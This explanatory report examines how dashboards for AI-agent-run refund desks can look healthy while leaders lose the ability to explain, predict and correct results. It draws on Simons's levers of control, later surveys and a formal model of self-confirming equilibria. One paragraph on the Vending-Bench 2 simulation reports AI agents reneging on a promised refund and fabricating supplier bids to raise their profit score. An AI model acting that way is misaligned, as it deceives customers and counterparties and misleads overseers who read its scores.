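# Why good performance metrics can hide loss of understanding in AI-run operations

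## What performance metrics show and what understanding an operation takes

Companies increasingly leave routine work, such as deciding on customer refunds, to AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. In an AI-run operation, agents make most of the routine decisions in a process or business, and people supervise. The supervisors follow the operation mostly through performance metrics such as cost per case, resolution rate and code shipped. These metrics can stay good, or even improve, while the people in charge become less able to explain the results, foresee failures or correct them. Management researchers, economists, psychologists and AI companies have all gathered evidence on how this happens and what prevents it, and some of that evidence is decades older than AI agents.

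### A refund desk and its dashboard

Refunds are a good first example because companies can buy AI agents that handle the whole process. On 30 November 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) added three functions to its customer-service agents, as PYMNTS reported in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). The software company Intercom sells a rival agent called Fin. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* describes a process in which, without any staff involvement, the agent works out what the customer wants, gathers evidence, checks the request against policy, issues the refund in the company's systems and confirms it with the customer.

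The manager of such a desk looks at a dashboard. AWS's *AI Agent performance dashboard* includes the share of contacts that needed further support, a "goal success rate" (the share of sessions in which agents resolved the customer's issue), and scores from 0 to 1 for choosing the right software tool and for staying faithful to the conversation. It covers the past week by default and three months at most. Intercom's equivalent, which Sher describes in *Fin AI Agent reporting*, puts three figures at the top, including the resolution rate and a customer experience score. Vendors now routinely claim resolution rates above 70%, according to Dynamic Business's *The complete guide to AI-native customer support platforms in 2026* (2026).

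The meaning of a resolution rate depends on what the vendor counts as resolved. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Sher states in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that this includes a frustrated customer who leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the case to a person. Intercom removes the resolution from the count if the customer later returns to the same conversation. The resolution still counts if the customer sends a new email three days later, as a user of the company's forum pointed out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026).

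Suppose that of 1,000 conversations, 300 end with a confirmation, 450 end in silence and 250 go to staff. The resolution rate counts the first two groups, so it is 75%, but the agents may have solved anywhere from 30% of the cases, if none of the silent customers was content, to 75%, if all of them were. Intercom lists confirmed and assumed resolutions separately, so a manager can see how wide the range is, but not where the true rate falls within it. Zendesk, another vendor, has a language model read each conversation and judge whether the agent met the request. That is probably better than counting silence as success, but somebody then has to check the model's judgments.

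Metrics can also miss fraud, even when they count every case correctly. Online shops often refund cheap goods on the strength of a photograph, because return shipping and inspection would cost more than the item. The trade site Practical Ecommerce notes that this assumes the photograph shows the actual product, and that customers can now generate convincing pictures of damage. An agent that accepts a fake closes the case quickly and pleases the customer, so every figure on the dashboard looks fine. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* (2026) reports that Scott Tannen, chief executive of the home-goods company Boll & Branch, noticed a refund request in which the tear did not look like fraying cotton and one image carried an AI watermark. A review of recent requests then found a handful more. Those fakes were crude, and the article does not establish how many better ones got through.

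A figure can also rise because of conduct that the people in charge would forbid. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The score is the money balance at the end, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, while rivals finished with $5,478 and $3,591. It also promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. The unpaid refund shows up in the balance only as a slightly higher total. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, reached a record average of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

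Performance metrics are still useful. PYMNTS reported in *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) that the time customer advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal spent on a case fell by 64% after they were given AI tools. It also reported that issuing a discount code, which used to take about 15 screens and ten minutes, now takes a typed prompt. Handling time is a sensible way to detect real gains like these.

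### Three tests of understanding

Understanding an operation well enough to run it means being able to explain why its results came about, predict how they would change, and correct them when they go wrong. A leader can be tested on each of these abilities.

If refund costs per order fell by a tenth last month, products may have improved, the agents may have rejected more valid claims, or customers may have abandoned their claims partway through. A leader who can explain the result can name the cause and give evidence against the alternatives. Saying that the agents are getting better is not an adequate explanation without evidence.

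Prediction is easier to score. Before raising the limit for automatic refunds from $50 to $100, the leader writes down how approvals, cost and fraud will change, then compares that forecast with the results a month later. The forecast is accurate enough if the leader would have made the same decision knowing the actual results.

The company has to correct errors before the losses exceed what it can bear. If the agents start accepting fake photographs, someone has to notice, find the rule or model version responsible, stop it and repair the damage in that time. A refund desk may have days to do this, while an operation that moves large payments may have minutes.

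A person can have one of the three abilities without the others. An engineer can end a fault by restoring last week's version of an agent without learning the cause, and a manager can extrapolate a trend correctly for years without knowing what drives it. So understanding can decline in one respect and hold steady in another. If an AI agent writes an explanation, it seems reasonable to count it as part of the leader's understanding only if the leader can check it, for instance by deriving a forecast from it and seeing whether the forecast comes true.

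*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and the paper notes that sensing can fail when indicators lag behind events or are too coarse. A resolution rate can have both faults, because it averages over every kind of case and counts a success before the customer has had time to discover otherwise. The paper also sets a sensible limit on what leaders need to know. A delivery company can reliably get its parcels delivered without deciding how its drivers steer. Similarly, the head of a refund desk can pass all three tests without knowing how an agent words its replies, so long as the wording does not drive the results.

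### Simons's four levers of control

Metrics are only one of the ways leaders steer an organization. In *Control in an Age of Empowerment*, Robert Simons (1995) used his field research in companies to describe four "levers of control". One lever, beliefs systems, communicates what an organization values. At Johnson & Johnson, senior managers met regularly with subordinates to go over the company's credo, and Simons credits the credo with guiding the search for solutions during the crisis over its painkiller Tylenol. Another lever, boundary systems, sets out what people must not do. For example, large consulting firms forbid their consultants to tell anyone, including their spouses, even the name of a client.

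Diagnostic control means comparing metrics with targets and acting only on deviations. Simons likens it to a pilot scanning cockpit dials. His example is the department store Nordstrom, which tracked its salespeople by sales per hour. The measure supported the store's famous service, but some employees said supervisors pressed them to under-report their hours, which raises sales per hour without increasing sales. Settling those claims cost more than $15 million.

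In interactive control, leaders regularly and personally question data, assumptions and plans, so that surprises reach them. At Pepsico, 60 or 70 people got to work when the weekly market-share figures came in, because they knew senior managers would call a meeting and ask them to explain what had changed. The questions are about what Simons calls strategic uncertainties, the unknowns that could make the current strategy wrong. For a refund desk, one such uncertainty is whether a photograph is still evidence of damage.

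Most of this carries over to AI agents fairly easily. A company can write down what it regards as fair treatment, set a sum above which an agent must ask a person, and attach targets to its dashboard. Interactive control is harder to carry over because Simons built it around face-to-face meetings in which subordinates defend their reading of the numbers, and a desk staffed by agents has few subordinates to take part.

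"Diagnostic" and "interactive" describe how leaders use a measure, so the same sales report can serve either purpose. One director uses it diagnostically, telling staff to flag any region more than 5% below plan and reading nothing in weeks when no region falls that far. Another uses it interactively, taking it into a Monday meeting and asking why the north sold more than anyone expected. Simons (1991), in *Strategic Orientation and Top Management Attention to Control Systems*, found this contrast between companies. Managers at Johnson & Johnson revised their profit plans intensively throughout the year, whereas most of the other businesses he studied fixed the plan once and left staff to report exceptions. He treats the two labels as ends of a continuum, and a company can combine them. Rathnasekara and Gooneratne (2020), in *Levers of control, complementariness, tensions and budget use*,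 describe a budget that served both uses at once.

The choice matters most when results are good. When an operation meets its target, a manager who uses the metric diagnostically has no reason to look further. Diagnostic control is designed this way to spare managers constant monitoring. In Simons's 1995 account, executives at the newspaper *USA Today* checked their weekly figures for unexpected successes as well as shortfalls. Few leaders have time to do that with every number they receive.

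### What the claim does and does not assert

This report examines the claim that an operation's metrics can hold steady or improve while its leaders do worse on the three tests over the same period. One well-documented case would be enough to show that this can happen. It is harder to establish how common the pattern is and whether AI agents make it more common.

Neither good nor bad metrics prove that the people in charge understand an operation less than they used to. Metrics may be good because those people know what they are doing. Metrics can also worsen when understanding is intact. For example, a product recall can double a company's refunds even though its managers expected the increase and can account for every payment.

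By Bayes' rule, good metrics multiply the odds that a leader understands the operation by P(good metrics | understands) / P(good metrics | does not understand). Suppose that in a calm quarter, leaders who understand their refund desk meet their targets 90% of the time, and leaders who don't understand it meet them 88% of the time. The factor is about 1.02, so an observer who started at even odds would end at only 50.6%. In a quarter that brings a new kind of fraud, the two rates might be 70% and 35%. The factor is then 2, and even odds become two to one. These rates are hypothetical, but under any similar assumptions, metrics reveal a leader's understanding mainly when conditions change, which is also when a lack of understanding does the most harm.

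### Three kinds of loss

People who complain that a company no longer understands its own operation may mean different things. Practitioners often use the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between what people understand about a system and what they need to understand to do their work on it, but this gap can arise in three ways.

People can lose a skill when they stop using it. A supervisor who judged damage claims by hand for ten years, then spent two years watching a dashboard instead, may no longer be able to tell a real tear from a false one.

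People can also fail to learn how a new system works in the first place. If the company replaces its refund rules with a group of agents that pass cases to one another, and nobody studies how they divide the work, no one will be able to predict what the agents will do with an unusual claim. A test of old skills would not reveal this gap, because the supervisor may spot torn cotton as well as ever.

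Finally, the records of why decisions were made can disappear. For example, someone might exempt one region from the photograph requirement during a postal strike, and a year after the strike ends the exemption might still be in force with no note of its purpose. Even skilled, well-trained people would then be unable to tell why it exists. Intercom advises companies to keep audit logs of every decision an agent takes and every change it writes, which helps a good deal in reconstructing what happened. But a log of actions may not record why a manager chose a rule, and that reason won't be found on a dashboard that goes back three months.

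These problems need different remedies. Practice maintains a skill, teaching and study build knowledge of a new system, and only a record made at the time preserves the reason for a decision. A company that pays for the wrong remedy may see no benefit.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The most direct evidence would come from following an AI-run operation for a year or more, recording its metrics and giving its leaders the three tests at intervals. Most research covers only part of that design. Field studies of firms run by people record how managers use their numbers over months, with real money at stake, but applying the findings to AI agents requires further argument. Formal theory can prove that good results and ignorance can persist together under stated assumptions, but it can't establish how often those assumptions hold.

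Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, because researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without AI, or to be paid on a measure or not. They can detect surrogation, the error of treating a measure as if it were the goal it was meant to stand for. But the tasks are usually short, and the participants seldom have a business to lose. Surveys reach far more working people than experiments do, but they record what people believe about their own understanding, and someone who has lost track of a system may misjudge how well they understand it. Case reports from AI laboratories and automated businesses come closest to the operations in question, but there are few of them, and they are often written by the company that built the system.

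## Field studies of how managers use metrics in firms run by people

In a series of studies published between 1987 and 1995, Simons of Harvard Business School found that many senior managers used one control system interactively. Most researchers in the 1980s had assumed that managers used these systems diagnostically. The senior managers Simons studied faced an older form of the difficulty that leaders of AI-run operations face, because they had to judge other people's work through reports.

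### Who Simons studied and how

Simons began with an intensive field study of Johnson & Johnson, which suggested that top managers give close personal attention to very few of their control systems and leave the rest to staff. To find out whether competitors did the same, he asked Johnson & Johnson's top managers to name their significant rivals. They named 19 companies, all large, publicly held and profitable, and 16 agreed to take part. Some ran several businesses with separate strategies, so Simons had 30 businesses to compare.

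Simons held about five interviews per company, averaging two hours each, with top managers and their direct subordinates. He also read internal documents and analysts' reports, and sat in on some meetings. He classified a system as interactive if the top manager described using it regularly and personally as a top priority and set the agenda of recurring meetings from it. He classified it as diagnostic if the manager had delegated it and relied on others to report problems. Subordinates independently confirmed both kinds of answer, which is important because executives may like to think of themselves as closely involved. Simons then sent a draft of his findings to all 30 businesses and checked it against the replies from 17 of them.

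*How new top managers use control systems as levers of strategic renewal* (Simons, 1994) followed ten newly appointed top managers for about 18 months. The managers used control systems to overcome inertia, communicate new agendas and keep people's attention on them. In a 1995 article, Simons reports that many new chief executives set demanding targets within months and raised the rewards and penalties attached to them, and that several division managers responded by making false accounting entries. He writes that one retail company based stock and markdown decisions on the false data and lost heavily. Even in firms run by people, then, reported performance can improve while those who read the reports become more mistaken about the business.

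### What makes a system interactive

Simons found that four conditions are typically present when leaders use a system interactively:

1. The information from the system is an important and recurring item on the agenda of the highest level of management.
2. Operating managers at all levels have to give it frequent and regular attention.
3. Superiors, subordinates and peers interpret the data together in face-to-face meetings.
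4. The participants continually challenge the data, the assumptions behind them and the plans for action.

A director who reads the refund desk's resolution rate every morning gives it top-level attention, but that meets only part of the definition. A monthly meeting where someone presents the rate and everyone accepts it still lacks the challenge and debate the definition requires.

### Why leaders chose one system

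Nineteen of the 30 businesses used exactly one system interactively and the rest diagnostically. Their choice of interactive system depended on the strategic uncertainties their top managers perceived.

| System used interactively | Businesses | How the businesses competed | What top managers were unsure about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program management (milestones and progress of projects) | 3 | Low cost and high volume | Whether new technology would change what customers needed |
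| Profit planning | 5 | New products at premium prices | How to win and keep market leadership |
| Brand revenue budgets | 6 | Mature brands and products | How to extend the life of existing products |
| Intelligence gathering | 3 | Patent-protected niches | Whether laws, regulation or public opinion would change |
| Human development (careers and succession) | 2 | Rapid growth into new markets | What organization and people the future would require |

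These managers ran low-cost businesses but did not spend much time on cost accounting. Efficiency was critical to their success, but people throughout the business already understood what determined it, so occasional reports of exceptions were enough. The managers worried instead that a competitor's technology would overtake their products. At a low-cost hospital supplier that Simons describes in the 1995 article, senior managers met for several days every month to debate roughly a dozen emerging technologies.

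Simons's low-cost producers could leave costs to diagnostic control because their employees understood the costs. If AI agents took over the work and those employees left, the manager would still get the same cost report and have no obvious reason to read it differently, even though nobody in the business could say what drives costs. Costs would then be a strategic uncertainty and no longer safe to monitor by exception, but the manager couldn't tell that from the report.

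Top managers at six businesses in the study tried to question everything, using every category of control system interactively. Three of the businesses had failed strategies and were losing money, two were successful but had new top managers, and one had just completed a major merger. The organizations reported "incredible stress". Top managers asked about information that many subordinates did not fully understand, and people put aside other work to find answers. Simons argues that prolonged questioning about everything risks overload and superficial analysis, and prevents leaders from signaling which uncertainties they consider most important. The six businesses kept this up for 8 to 12 months, and their top managers went back to using a single system interactively as the crises eased.

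The episodes had benefits. Making all systems interactive helped the new head of one loss-making business learn its critical aspects and judge the people in it. Another loss-making business held weekly "Back on track" meetings. In the short term it cut staff by 20% and overheads by 25%, while productivity rose by 12% and volume by 6%. Simons had no comparable business that went through such a crisis without the meetings, so it is unclear how much of the recovery they caused.

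The remaining five businesses used no system interactively. One was small enough for its head to manage through personal contact, and another sold most of its output to a sister company, so it had little exposure to the market. A third is more like an automated company. Its staff were installing the most advanced planning systems of the day, but the top manager declined to get involved with them. Managers there complained that the planners did not understand the mechanics of the operations and that the business was drifting.

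Leaders can also make this choice process by process. *Management control systems for business processes in uncertain environments*, a case study of a European high-technology start-up, found that the company relied more on interactive controls for inherently unpredictable processes. On a refund desk, leaders taking this approach would question damage claims closely and rely on the dashboard for duplicate charges.

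### From a surprise to a changed plan

Simons's account of the newspaper *USA Today* shows how interactive control works. Every Friday, senior managers received a simple package of three reports. The figures, which ranged from year-to-date totals to individual advertisers' accounts, covered advertising volume against plan, volume already committed to future issues, and new business by type of client. The managers then met key subordinates face to face to work out what the figures meant and what to do. Proposals from these meetings included a market-survey service for automotive clients, color advertisements smaller than a full page, inserts for single customers, and using circulation salespeople to sell advertising space in regional locations.

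Simons does not say which figure prompted each idea, but here is a plausible example. Suppose the Friday package shows car advertising 15% below plan for the coming month and everything else on target. A manager using the report diagnostically might tell the sales team to make up the shortfall. In the meeting, the head of car accounts says that three manufacturers have cut back because they can't tell whether their advertisements reach likely buyers. A colleague objects that one of the three always cuts its spending at this time of year, and last year's figures confirm it. A salesperson calls the other two, who say they do want better information about buyers. The group decides to offer car companies a market survey and predicts that both will return within two months. If they don't, the explanation was probably wrong, and the group has to look for another.

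Whenever managers at Johnson & Johnson revised their profit forecasts, they asked a standard set of questions: what had changed since the previous forecast, why, and what they were going to do about it. Answering them takes much the same abilities as passing the three tests of understanding.

The process depends on the right data reaching the meeting. Hedberg and Jönsson argued in 1978 that control systems filter information, making it uniform and removing the signs of disruptive change. In *Interactive Control Systems*, a chapter of his book *Levers of Control*, Simons accepts that diagnostic systems constrain innovation and the search for opportunities. This filtering can affect an interactive meeting too. If the Friday package had contained only total advertising volume, a gain in one category could have hidden the loss of the car companies, and nobody would have known to ask about them.

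### A ceramics company before and after a crisis

Most of Simons's evidence compares companies with one another. *From diagnostic to interactive style of management control* (Martínez Ramos and Gutiérrez Hidalgo, 2003) studies a change within one ceramics manufacturer. Before 2000, its board of directors discussed large, exhaustive reports every month, a practice the researchers classify as diagnostic. After a crisis in 2000, the board created new reports based on non-financial indicators. Directors reviewed these every week and spent long hours on the results and the questions that arose from them. Most of the middle managers took part.

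Before the crisis, the board already had exhaustive reports and enough meetings. This suggests that a company can report and discuss a great deal without much interactive control. But the ceramics company changed the content and frequency of its reports and the number of people involved all at once, so it is impossible to tell from this case which change helped most.

The ceramics company began intensive questioning after a crisis, as did the three loss-making businesses in Simons's study. If leaders usually wait for bad results before they ask hard questions, they will start late in an operation whose metrics stay good while its problems build up.

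### Later tests of Simons's ideas

In *The effects of the interactive use of management control systems* (2004), Bisbe and Otley surveyed 58 medium-sized Spanish manufacturers to test Simons's suggestion that interactive control fosters successful product innovation. They pointed out that interactive control might lead a company to launch more new products, or might help it earn more from the products it launches. The survey did not support the idea that interactive control generally increases innovation. It may do so only in companies that innovate little. In highly innovative companies, more interactive control went with less innovation, perhaps because discussion weeds out weak ideas. The survey did support the idea that companies benefit more from innovation when managers use their control systems interactively.

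In *Management control systems and strategy*, Henri (2006) surveyed top managers at 383 Canadian manufacturers. Companies that used performance measures interactively scored higher in innovativeness, organizational learning, market orientation and entrepreneurship, while those that used them diagnostically scored lower. Organizational learning is the outcome closest to understanding in any of these surveys, but it was measured by managers' ratings, not by testing what people had learned.

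For *An empirical analysis of the levers of control framework*, Widener (2007) surveyed 122 chief financial officers about how the four levers work together. The levers depended on and complemented one another, and companies that faced more strategic uncertainty and risk put more weight on them. It is therefore hard to attribute a benefit to any one lever, because a company with lively review meetings probably also has clearer rules and better reports than its rivals.

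The choice of system also seems to matter. Bisbe and Malagueño (2009), in *The choice of interactive control systems under different innovation management modes*, surveyed 57 medium-sized Spanish firms. They found that how a firm managed innovation was associated with which system its managers used interactively, and that the fit between the two influenced how much product innovation the firm produced. This agrees with Simons's view that leaders should choose a system to suit the problem.

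The most recent test, *Harnessing the synergy of control mechanisms* (2026), applied structural equation modeling, which estimates several linked relationships at once, to data from organizations in various industries. Organizations that put more emphasis on boundary and diagnostic controls tended to use more interactive control, and those that used more interactive control tended to have a more effective control system overall. Boundary and diagnostic controls had no significant direct link with effectiveness. A survey of this kind cannot establish that the causes run in that order, but if they do, rules and dashboards help a company insofar as they give its leaders something to discuss.

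### Weaknesses of the evidence

Most of the surveys ask managers to rate their own companies. A generally optimistic manager will give high marks both for how often leaders debate the numbers and for how well the company learns, so the two will correlate even if debate has no effect. Simons reduced this problem by checking with subordinates, but a questionnaire sent to one executive per firm has no such check.

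Researchers have also measured different things under the name "interactive". Bisbe, Batista-Foguet and Chenhall (2007), in *Defining management accounting constructs*, identified five properties in Simons's writing: intensive use by top managers, intensive use by operating managers, frequent face-to-face challenge and debate, a focus on strategic uncertainties, and involvement by leaders that inspires people without intruding on their work. These properties do not always occur together. For example, a chief executive who checks the numbers every day and shouts at anyone below target would score high on the first and low on the last. The results of a survey that mainly measures how often leaders look at the data may therefore conflict with those of a survey that mainly measures debate, because the two studied different behavior.

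Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Successful companies may have more time for long discussions, which would make questioning look more useful than it is. Trouble may also prompt companies to start questioning, as it did at the ceramics company, which would make questioning look harmful. Following the same firms for several years would help, but most of these surveys recorded each firm only once.

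The small samples also make it easy to miss a real effect. Suppose the true correlation between questioning and innovation is 0.2, which is modest but large enough to matter. At the usual 5% significance level, a survey of 58 firms would detect it only about a third of the time, compared with about 98% for a survey of 383 firms. Bisbe and Otley's failure to find a general effect on innovation is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

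None of these studies gave leaders anything like the three tests of understanding. Simons's field notes support the narrower claim that leaders who questioned people about the numbers learned things they would not have learned by comparing the numbers with targets. The claim is believable and the examples are detailed, but it is uncertain how large the benefit is and how often companies get it.

### Whether leaders ever understood their firms

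Some people doubt that there was much understanding to lose. In the blog post *The Enterprise Was Never in Control*, azade argues that the head of a large company has never known what happens at its lowest levels. Messages change as they pass through layers of management, departments unknowingly duplicate each other's work, and failures stay hidden in reports until they become crises. On this view, an AI agent that misreads its instructions is no worse than an ordinary middle manager, and large companies can manage both with the reviews, audits, second opinions and contingency plans they already use.

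The description of large companies is largely right, and Simons's studies offer some support for it. In them, division managers falsified their accounts, planners did not understand operations, and in a crisis subordinates could not always explain the information they handled. Nearly every big firm would have failed a standard that required its chief executive to understand everything personally.

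But leaders could usually find someone who understood. The chief executive of a retailer in 1990 probably couldn't tell a worn seam from a factory fault, but people in the returns department could, and a persistent executive could reach them with a few questions. At the hospital supplier, the people who kept costs down knew what determined them, so senior managers were free to think about technology. Leaders understood their firms partly through access to people like these. If agents handle the returns and nobody else examines the goods, the chief executive loses that access, even though he or she personally knows as much as before.

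This also weakens azade's comparison between agents and middle managers. The coping methods on the list, such as second opinions and reviews of important decisions, require a reviewer who knows the work. A company can formally keep every approval step even after everyone able to judge the cases has left.

### Whether questioning an agent can serve the same purpose

An agent has some advantages over a subordinate in a review meeting. It can search every refund case from the past month, while a department head remembers a few dozen. It can answer at any hour and work through twenty follow-up questions without falling behind on other work. The companies Simons studied limited themselves to one interactive system largely because questioning took so much of people's time and attention. If agents can prepare the analysis, leaders may be able to question more of the business than they could in 1991,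 although their own attention will still be limited.

Other benefits of the old meetings are harder to reproduce. When managers at Pepsico prepared for questions about market share, dozens of people had to study the same figures, and they kept what they learned for the next problem. If an agent prepares the answer, perhaps only the leader learns anything. Peers at a meeting could also contradict a colleague from their own experience, as one did who knew that a car company always cut its spending at that time of year. A second agent may raise a useful objection, but if it uses the same model and records as the first, it may well repeat the first one's mistake.

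An agent can also give a plausible explanation that is not the real reason for its decisions. People do this too, so leaders have always needed ways to check. Suppose the agent attributes a rise in damage claims to a new courier. The head of the refund desk can ask for claims broken down by courier, have someone open 50 returned parcels, and predict that claims will fall in the one region that is going back to the old courier. If the leader instead accepts the answer because it sounds reasonable, the conversation resembles interactive control but lacks its most important part, challenging the data and assumptions.

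Management-control researchers do not appear to have tested how well this works. In *Towards a new paradigm of management control* (November 2025), Sebban and Charaf reviewed 57 articles on AI in management control from 2010 to mid-2025. They found that AI improves management-control tools, for example through automation and better prediction. They also describe a possible shift to semi-autonomous agents supervised by controllers, the staff who run a company's planning and reporting, but conclude that this shift remains underexplored. The 2026 study of how the levers combine does not test it either, since it covers relationships among controls in organizations generally.

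A company with many similar refund desks could run the missing test itself. At half of the desks, chosen at random, the head would question the agents every week and check their answers against actual cases, while the other heads continued to watch the dashboard. After six months, the company would give all the heads the three tests of understanding, planting a fault in the agents' rules to test correction. The comparison would be most informative if both groups had equally good metrics throughout.

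## Theories of how results stay good while understanding falls

An operation's results can hold up, or even improve, for a long time after the people in charge stop understanding it. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers have described several ways this can happen, the simplest of which takes only arithmetic to explain.

### Rare failures inside a good average

In a hypothetical example, a refund desk handles 10,000 cases a month, 98% of them routine and 2% unusual. The company replaces the desk's staff with AI agents that are slightly better at routine cases and much worse at unusual ones.

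| | Success on 9,800 routine cases | Success on 200 unusual cases | Overall success | Overall success if 20% of cases were unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 97% (294 failures) | 90% (20 failures) | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| Agents | 99% (98 failures) | 20% (160 failures) | 97.4% | 83.2% |

The dashboard shows a gain of half a percentage point, and total failures fall from 314 to 258. But failures on unusual cases rise from 20 to 160. The company is worse off than before if an unusual failure costs more than 1.4 times as much as a routine one, which is likely when the unusual cases include stolen accounts and organized fraud.

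The agents have a better overall success rate than the staff only while unusual cases make up less than about 2.8% of the total. If forged photographs spread and unusual cases reached 20%, the agents would do far worse than the staff. The manager can't foresee this from the dashboard, because agents that succeeded on 97.6% of routine cases and 88% of unusual ones would also score 97.4% today, but 95.7% after the change.

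The company could report unusual cases separately, but someone would have to recognize them. A random check of 100 cases will contain two unusual ones on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. The old staff saw 200 unusual cases a month and learned what they looked like. Once the agents take over, people at the company stop learning about the cases the agents handle worst.

The example proves only that this can happen. Agents that beat the staff on unusual cases too would raise the average without hiding anything.

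### Forecasts that are right about everything tried

A company that never tries a better alternative can also do worse than it should, even without any bad forecasts or failed cases. Neshenko and Ryall (2026) model this mathematically in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*. In their model, every firm in a market has its own AI agent, which chooses the firm's business model and tries to maximize the present value of the firm's cash flow.

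Each agent has an "awareness frame". This contains a catalog of the business models it can choose, a catalog of the consequences it can record, and a set of candidate theories about which choices lead to which consequences. The agent gives each theory a probability. The catalogs can have trillions of entries, but they are finite. In every period the agent repeats four steps:

1. It updates the probabilities of its theories by Bayes' rule, using the latest results.
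2. It forecasts what each business model in the catalog would earn over a fixed number of future periods.
3. It chooses the business model with the highest forecast, and the firm adopts it.
4. It observes the consequences of that choice, but not what the other business models would have produced.

Neshenko and Ryall prove that the market will almost surely come arbitrarily close to a self-confirming equilibrium in finite time. In this state, each agent makes the best choice according to its own forecasts, and the probabilities it gives to its firm's future experiences differ from the true probabilities by at most a small number, ε. Forecasts about what the firms try become accurate because theories that fit the results gain probability at the expense of theories that don't. But a firm gets no results from business models it never adopts, so nobody finds or corrects the errors in forecasts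 about them.

For example, suppose option A earns 10 per period, exactly as the agent forecasts. The agent believes option B would earn 8, but B would actually earn 14. The agent therefore chooses A every period, and the results confirm its forecast each time. Its measured forecasting error is zero, but the firm earns 4 less per period than it could.

An agent that was unsure about B might still try it. Suppose it gives B a 25% chance of earning 14 and a 75% chance of earning 6, which averages 8. One trial costs 2 on average, and if B earns 14, the firm gains 4 in every later period. Ignoring discounting, the trial is worthwhile if the agent plans more than 3 periods ahead. If the agent sees only a 1% chance of 14 but still expects 8 on average, it would have to plan more than 51 periods ahead. So firms get stuck when their agents don't plan far enough ahead or are confident in a wrong belief.

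In an example from Neshenko and Ryall, ignorance raises profits. Two firms choose how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Both firms initially expect a profit of 837 from producing 22.5 units, 778 from 30 units and 534 from 45 units, so both choose 22.5. The price is then 55 and each earns about 1,013, ignoring random noise in the price. Either firm could earn 1,125 by producing 30 units while the other stayed at 22.5, but neither finds this out. If both moved to 30 units, the price would fall to 40, which would benefit customers, but each firm would earn only 900.

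Outsiders may be unable to tell that a market has reached such an equilibrium. A firm might have settled permanently on researching and launching new products, with each launch winning 40% to 60% of its market. The firm would look innovative even though its agent had in practice stopped considering other strategies. The firm's own records would give better clues, because they would show accurate forecasts and hardly any business models adopted for the first time. A leader who relied on such an agent could pass the prediction test for small changes to current practice and still be badly wrong about anything the firm had not tried.

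### Why managers with high profits leave the agent alone

A manager could break the equilibrium by looking for a business model that isn't in the agent's catalog. Neshenko and Ryall calculate when this is worthwhile for a manager who hopes to find a cheaper way of operating. The manager should search if

η·δ^d·(2ω − 1)·s / (1 − δ) > K + φ + η·(1 − δ^d)·V

Here η is the chance that the search succeeds, s is the saving per period if it does, and d is the number of periods the market takes to settle again. The discount factor δ is the present value of 1 unit of profit received one period from now. ω is the probability the manager assigns to the market returning to comfortable profits rather than turning fiercely competitive. K is the cost of searching, φ covers other losses such as retaliation by rivals, and V is the value of carrying on as before.

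Suppose η is 0.5, δ is 0.9, d is 2, ω is 0.8, s is 20, and K and φ add up to 10. The left side is 48.6. The right side is 29 for a firm whose present course is worth 200, so its manager should search, but 105 for a firm whose present course is worth 1,000, so its manager should leave the agent alone. Both managers are acting rationally, but the one with better results has less reason to find out what the agent has missed.

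This conclusion depends on the saving being the same for both firms. A firm with five times the value may well be five times as large and save five times as much. The left side of the formula would then be 243 for that firm, and its manager should search too. The formula also assumes that a successful search costs the firm all of its usual profit for d periods. A company that tried the new model in one region would lose much less. High profits therefore discourage searching most when the possible gain is small compared with the existing business and the firm can't run a limited trial.

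### How much depends on the model's assumptions

Neshenko and Ryall prove their result mathematically and use no data from real firms. They emphasize that a market can settle quickly, but their theorem puts no limit on how long that takes.

They assume that one of each agent's candidate theories correctly describes how the firm's results come about, and they call this assumption strong and deliberately favorable to AI. Without it, the agents might keep making forecasting errors, which would at least warn the people in charge that something was wrong.

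They also assume that the relationship between choices and results never changes. In the earlier example, if the earnings from option A fell from 10 to 7, the agent would switch to B, expecting 8, and discover that it earns 14. Worse results can therefore lead to the correction of an error that persisted while results were good. Similarly, the ceramics company and the loss-making businesses in the field studies began asking hard questions only after things had gone wrong.

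The most doubtful assumption is that only people can add something new to the frame. Neshenko and Ryall argue that people can sense that their picture of the world is incomplete, and that current AI systems can't, because they believe AI lacks abilities such as causal reasoning, learning from few examples and setting its own goals. Much of their evidence dates from 2017 to 2024, which is too old to establish what AI agents can do in late 2026. It includes a 2023 comparison in which AI systems did much worse than people on abstract puzzles. They acknowledge that the gap may be temporary, and that a person could help simply by being aware of different things from the agent.

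The limit also depends partly on what the company permits. In the model, the frame is what the company's software allows the agent to propose and record. A company could let an agent add new business models or metrics to its catalogs.

But giving agents that power would not by itself prevent firms from getting stuck, since Option B was in the catalog all along. Neshenko and Ryall also prove that once additions to the catalogs stop, the market settles into a new self-confirming equilibrium. The remedy is to try options that look inferior, and software can do this. Engineers have long built recommendation systems that occasionally show users a random item to learn from their reactions. A refund desk could handle 2% of its cases with an untested procedure, although trying out an entire business model this way would be much harder.

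Neshenko and Ryall point out that the same theory applies to firms run by people. They argue that AI makes firms settle faster because its choices are less noisy. This seems plausible, because employees sometimes try something new when they misunderstand an instruction or disagree with it, and an agent that always picks the option with the highest forecast makes fewer of these accidental experiments.

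### The capability trap

A firm can get stuck in a similar way when deciding how its people spend their time. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, studied one company's attempts to improve two of its core processes. When output falls short, managers can tell people to work harder or give them time to improve the process. Working harder raises output immediately, whereas improving the process lowers output at first and raises it only later. So managers under pressure cut the time for improvement, output rises, and the process deteriorates too slowly for anyone to connect the decline with the cut.

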